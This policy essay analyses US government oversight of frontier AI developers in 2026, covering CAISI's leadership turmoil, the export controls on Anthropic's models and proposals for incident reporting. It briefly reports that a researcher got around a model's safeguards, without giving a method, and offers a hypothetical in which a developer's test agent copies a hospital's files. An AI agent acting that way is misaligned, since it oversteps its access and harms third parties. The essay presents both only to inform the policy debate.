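The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had three heads between April and August. The White House removed the first, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* linked his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term. Fall resigned after about three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express (2026). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director in August and still held both jobs in early November.

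Burns's removal probably made the post harder to fill. Most people who know how to build frontier models have worked for one of the few companies that build them. If the White House rules out candidates from a company it dislikes, the Center has fewer good people to choose from, and the remaining candidates may doubt that the job will last.

The Center also became less visible. In May, the Commerce Department removed its website's description of the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and didn't explain why. The agreements seem to have continued, since Financial Express still listed all three companies among the Center's partners in August. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the Center from publishing its assessments of models. Members of Congress began asking about this in August, and the Center was still not publishing its research in November,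 as Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported.

Testing continued, so a developer could still learn privately what the Center had found in its model. Others lost more, because a hospital choosing an AI system could no longer read an independent assessment of it, and a small developer could not learn from faults in larger companies' models.

After Trump decided in September to call AI "super intelligence", the Center took its third name in less than a year and a half, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's main web page on AI, first posted in 2017, was titled *Super intelligence* by 30 September.

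On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the Center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. It relied on two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and it did not name the office. The White House did not respond to its specific questions about the Center. The account is plausible, but it is unclear what "report" means. Staff might brief the White House on results that the Commerce Secretary already has, or they might need White House agreement before telling a developer about a fault.

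### The export controls on Anthropic

The restrictions on Anthropic in June are the best test of who matters when the government and a developer disagree. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from wide release because of the model's hacking abilities. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public version with added safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government beforehand and received its approval, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). No agency had the legal power to license model releases, so the approval was presumably an informal assurance.

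*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explained that an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed this on to officials. On 12 June, three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Anthropic would now need a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

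Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. Anthropic replied that the bypass had found only minor security flaws, which other public models could also find. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) noted that the reason for the controls was still in dispute. A security researcher who had seen the Amazon work described it as defensive research. Another report, from a single source, suggested officials were worried about a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had never raised this with it.

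One unconfirmed source is not enough to establish what happened, but if the report was right, the government had the kind of counterintelligence information that the White House had promised developers in October 2024, and it restricted the company's models without passing the warning on.

#### Who spoke to Anthropic

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after 12 June. On Monday 15 June they went to the Commerce Department, where Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, joined the meeting. Fall, the Center's director, also held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials that day, according to Transformer. Lutnick held regular calls with the company.

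A senior administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the model's weaknesses had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence 2026: *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic, which had worked with the government on testing, was now negotiating with officials who doubted its good faith.

#### Who decided

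The Commerce Department had legal authority over the decision. Transformer described the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. By its account, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had less influence than the others, although he signed the letter. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, wanted terms friendlier to industry.

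On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after a review. The controls had lasted 18 days.

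Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the legal basis, which lets the department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. Lutnick also relied on a rule that allows officials to require a licence when an item might reach foreign military intelligence. But people usually use a model over the internet without receiving a copy of it, and experts questioned whether this counts as an export.

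#### What the Center's tests contributed

Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, and his office seems to have tested it a few days before Anthropic switched it off. Transformer concluded that these tests had little influence on the outcome. The testers may have missed the bypass, or they may have found it and considered it minor, as Anthropic did. A published assessment could have shown which, but that same month the administration stopped the Center from publishing.

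Transformer also pointed out that Anthropic's technical report on the two models listed several weaknesses found by the British AI Security Institute, the Center's counterpart, and none found by the Center. The same was true of OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6. The comparison is unflattering to the Center, but companies choose which findings to credit, and both companies had publicly credited the Center in 2025. The Center may have found weaknesses that it asked them to keep private.

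OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 was smoother, though the Center again had only a peripheral role in the decision. At the government's request, the company first released the model to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. It called this a "short-term step" until the administration had a repeatable process.

In both cases, developers had a contact for testing, but that contact had no defined role in deciding what would happen to the model. Jassy's warning reached senior officials through a chief executive, and a researcher at a less prominent company might have struggled to get the same attention.

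### The offices a developer might call

The table shows whom a developer would probably contact in early December 2026.

| Subject | Likely contact | Source of its role | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary tests of a new model | CAISSI | Commerce Department designation and company agreements | Cannot approve or stop a release |
| Whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model" | NSA, with the Treasury and CISA | Executive Order 14409 | Covers hacking only |
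| Breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | Super Intelligence Force | The October 2026 demand for incident reports | No published form or deadline |
| Carrying out the September accord | Super Intelligence Force | Voluntary accord | Covers only the companies that signed |
| Suspected foreign spying | FBI, or the NSA through a partnership | The FBI's usual work; the 2026 memorandum | No agency is in charge |
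| Export licences | Commerce Department | Export control law | Unclear how far the law covers access to models |

The first two rows overlap because both cover hacking. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reported that the Commerce Department was managing the existing voluntary reviews and had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and, by early October, Google. Curi did not mention the Center, but it is the obvious office within Commerce to do the technical work.

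#### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump gave the Super Intelligence Force a much wider contact role than the Center had. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, it would coordinate the government's engagement with "Super Intelligence Companies", consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. The 2024 memorandum had made the Center's predecessor the main contact only for testing and findings of danger.

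Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Lutnick is not among the leaders, although the Center is part of his department.

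The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window to decide how the government should handle AI, as Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported. Its leaders divided the work among three committees, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*:

- Michael leads one on reporting and response, which is designing the system for developers' warnings.
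- Kupor leads one on critical infrastructure.
- Ferguson leads one on law enforcement and responsibility.

Clayton and Cairncross run a separate group on carrying out the accord that several companies signed in September.

The Force also commissioned a risk report from the president's science and technology advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and the control of models. Clayton said Sacks would lead it. Sacks knows the industry well, but Curi placed him among the officials most wary of new regulation, so critics may question the report if it recommends little.

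The 120-day deadline applies to the Force's own work, not to the advisers' report. According to CNA, the White House established the Force for only those 120 days, so developers could lose their new contact in February 2027 unless Trump extends the Force's term.

The Justice Department has already created a task force that will be its main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Its members include representatives of the FBI and the department's National Security Division. The arrangement could help an FBI warning about a spy reach the right developer, though the task force's listed duties mostly concern investigations and prosecutions.

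On 3 December, members of the Force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The government also shared an assessment with the developers. Officials and companies discussed recent AI discoveries that might weaken encryption, and repeated the government's view that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

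Microsoft has a testing agreement with the Center but was not on the White House's list for that meeting. Meta and Nvidia attended, but neither is among the five companies with which the Center has announced testing agreements. Neither office therefore has a formal relationship with every major developer.

### The case for a civilian testing center

The Center's staff understand the models. Transformer described them as among the best technical talent in Washington, citing Paul Christiano, the Center's head of AI safety, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. Companies also trust the Center enough to give it versions of their models with safeguards removed, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the Center more money and support. Because the Center is not a regulator or an intelligence agency, companies have less to fear from showing it an unfinished model.

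As a civilian body, the Center can publish its findings when the administration allows it. Publication lets outside researchers check its methods and makes it harder for a minister or a company to misrepresent a result. The Associated Press compared this with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles into walls and publish what they learn.

The main complaint is that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has to listen to the Center, and June's events support this. Giving the Center the power to ban models would be one answer, but it might make companies more guarded. Officials who want to restrict a model could instead be required to get the Center's written assessment first and explain any disagreement with it. This lesser power would be enough to fix the problem seen in June.

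Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, questioned what government testing is for if companies set up their own evaluation teams and hire outside auditors, as the White House wants. One reason for government testing is independence, because a developer pays its auditor and can replace it. A developer can also turn the Center away while testing is voluntary, but the Center doesn't rely on the developer's fees. The Center can also ask nuclear or intelligence experts for help that a private auditor may not be able to get.

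The Center's methods also need work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Any other office that took over the testing would have the same problem.

Finally, the Center still depends on other agencies to find out whether anyone is trying to steal the models it tests.

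### The case for an intelligence-led channel

Intelligence agencies have information about spies that developers can't get elsewhere, and the shortest route for a warning is from the agency to the company, perhaps through the FBI. Sending it through a standards body would add a step and more people who might leak it.

Clayton could improve this channel more than most officials because he can settle disputes between agencies over tearlines and now also leads the group in regular contact with the companies. In principle, he could hear from a developer what its security team needs and then press the agencies to provide it, but no public report shows that he has done so.

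The agencies can also connect attacks on different companies, as they did in the September 2026 advisory on Chinese distillation.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that putting Clayton and Michael in leading roles treats model safety as a national security matter for the executive branch to settle in secret. In his view, this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. An intelligence agency has little reason to examine whether a model discriminates against job applicants, and it might classify its findings if it did.

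Toh's criticism is strongest where ordinary people need the information to protect themselves. It applies less to warnings about spies, because those warnings have to stay secret to work. An intelligence agency could handle them without also controlling what the public learns about a model's faults.

The NSA has conflicts of its own. It may prefer to keep a useful hacking method secret, and it is part of the Defense Department, which has been in a legal fight with Anthropic. Nextgov, which published *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026), also reported in June that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 amid that dispute. If a contract dispute can cut the agency off from a model, it could also disrupt the exchange of warnings, unless someone deliberately keeps that exchange separate from the dispute.

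### The case for the White House

The White House can make other departments act. In June, senior officials there and the Treasury Secretary pushed for a settlement with Anthropic, and a company facing a similar order would want to reach them. A White House office can also bring together the NSA, Commerce and the FBI when each has part of the answer.

Supporters of a closer link between the Center and the White House think it could give the Center more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument is serious because the Center is a small office several levels below a cabinet secretary. Its results would also be more useful if decision-makers read them.

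Critics told the Associated Press that the executive branch might politicise decisions on subjects such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and alter or tone down the Center's findings to please the industry. The reporting doesn't show that this has happened, though the White House has already removed a director after four days. The administration has also stopped the Center from publishing, so outsiders would find it hard to detect such interference.

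The White House is also divided. Curi reported that Bessent and Wiles had encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Michael feared that new rules would slow development or reduce competition. A developer could get different advice depending on whom it called, and large companies with friends in the administration would have the best chance of finding a sympathetic official. A contact that depends on a few advisers may also disappear when the president changes.

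The Center remains the best main contact because most of what developers and the government need to discuss is technical, but it shouldn't be the only one. A named intelligence official could handle warnings about spies, and the White House could decide the rare cases in which officials want to stop a release. The 2024 memorandum divided responsibilities in a similar way, but it didn't publicly name anyone to deliver the warnings.

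### The bill to put the Center into law

The Center exists because successive Commerce secretaries have wanted it, and a future secretary could abolish it. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish it in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the bill. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

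The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would have to provide the money in separate spending laws. The Center received $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

Obernolte considers his own bill's figure too low. He proposed raising it to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew exactly how much the Center needed. In July he estimated the final figure would be "closer to $100 million". The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported an increase, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the amendment. Transformer explained that House rules currently limit the amount to $20 million.

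Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, also told the committee that the Center could use more resources. He pointed out that people who can test advanced models could earn far more in the private sector. Obernolte had proposed removing a limit on how many such experts the Center could hire, but he withdrew that amendment too.

The Associated Press puts the Center's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much money as the Center. Much of the difference comes from how they count the Center's funding. The Associated Press uses $10 million, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer uses about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year loan of $10 million from a government technology fund, and this implies a British budget of a little under $90 million. A Center budget of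 $20 million would still be far below either British figure.

A law would protect the Center from being quietly closed, but would not require anyone to follow its advice. The bill calls for a study of whether the Center needs more authority and whether it should leave NIST. Some committee members have discussed moving it to the Energy, Defense or State departments, partly because the Commerce Department's job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning people about a profitable product. The Defense Department has more expertise on military uses, but it also has a dispute with Anthropic.

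The committee vote is the last confirmed step. The bill still has to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the president. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so if both chambers haven't passed the bill by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### Should developers have to report?

Trump has rejected calls for more regulation, arguing that it would hold the United States back in its competition with China, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Kupor told Curi that AI changes so quickly that fixed rules could soon be out of date and have unintended effects. He and other officials also think the accord has indirect legal force, because once an outside auditor reports a problem to a company's board, directors who ignore it or mislead investors about it could face serious trouble under securities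 law.

The speed of AI development is a good argument against writing detailed technical standards into law. It is a weaker argument against requiring developers to report serious incidents, because that duty can depend on what happened rather than on how the model works. A rule about systems entering someone else's computer without permission will probably still make sense when today's models are obsolete. Securities law is only a partial substitute for such a rule because it protects investors, and a break-in at a small charity might matter a great deal to the charity without affecting the developer's finances.

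Michael gave a more political reason for acting without Congress. He said the Force wants a framework that gives the public confidence in the companies, because otherwise "535 legislators" might write a law that "could kill the industry", according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. He promised on 4 November that the Force would publish a guide to existing laws within a week or two. The guide could help developers, but it can't create a reporting duty that those laws don't contain.

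The best argument for voluntary reporting is that people are more open when they aren't afraid of punishment. An engineer may mention an odd result to a trusted government tester long before a lawyer would call it an incident. Under a strict rule, a company might send hundreds of trivial reports to avoid blame, and an office with a $10 million budget would struggle to read them all.

Supporters of compulsory reporting reply that without a requirement, only careful companies will volunteer information. Toh argues that letting developers police their own models weakens independent checks on systems that can harm the public. He adds that such important decisions need a public explanation. The victims of an incident also have a claim to know about it, and they never agreed to let the developer decide whether to disclose it.

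Suppose Halden, the fictional developer, discovers on a Friday evening that one of its test agents has copied files from a hospital. Because the Force's demand for immediate disclosure is vague, Halden's lawyers may well spend the weekend deciding whom to call. A short rule could require the company to notify the hospital and one named office within, say, 72 hours, and provide that a prompt and honest report would not be the sole basis for a penalty. Such a rule would limit Halden's freedom but leave it with less to worry about.

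Congress has considered less strict measures. On the same day as H.R. 9363, the House Science Committee approved a bill that would require NIST to run a voluntary programme for tracking AI flaws. A broader draft bill by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor, but not to follow the auditor's advice. In July, Transformer judged that the draft had almost no chance of passing in this Congress because most Democrats thought it would override too many state laws.

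Another possibility is an organisation run by the industry. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes a proposal for Clayton to let AI companies set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. Stockbrokers in the United States already have one, which can discipline its members under the supervision of a federal agency. A similar body for AI could update its rules faster than Congress. But without a supervisor or a legal duty to join, it would have little power over a company that stayed out.

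The export controls weaken the claim that the present system is voluntary. Lutnick threatened Anthropic by letter with criminal and civil penalties, and the company had no published rule to consult beforehand. Hoefer warned that when officials make policy through individual actions, each decision becomes a precedent, and together these precedents can start to work like a rule that nobody openly debated. Developers may avoid a reporting law but still face sudden orders, which are much harder to predict.

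Testing before release should probably stay voluntary for now, because the government relies on companies' cooperation to do it well. The case for compulsion is stronger for serious incidents that have already affected someone outside the company. Trump may not need Congress for this, since Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reports on models in 2023, but he would have to revive a method he abandoned on his first day back in office.
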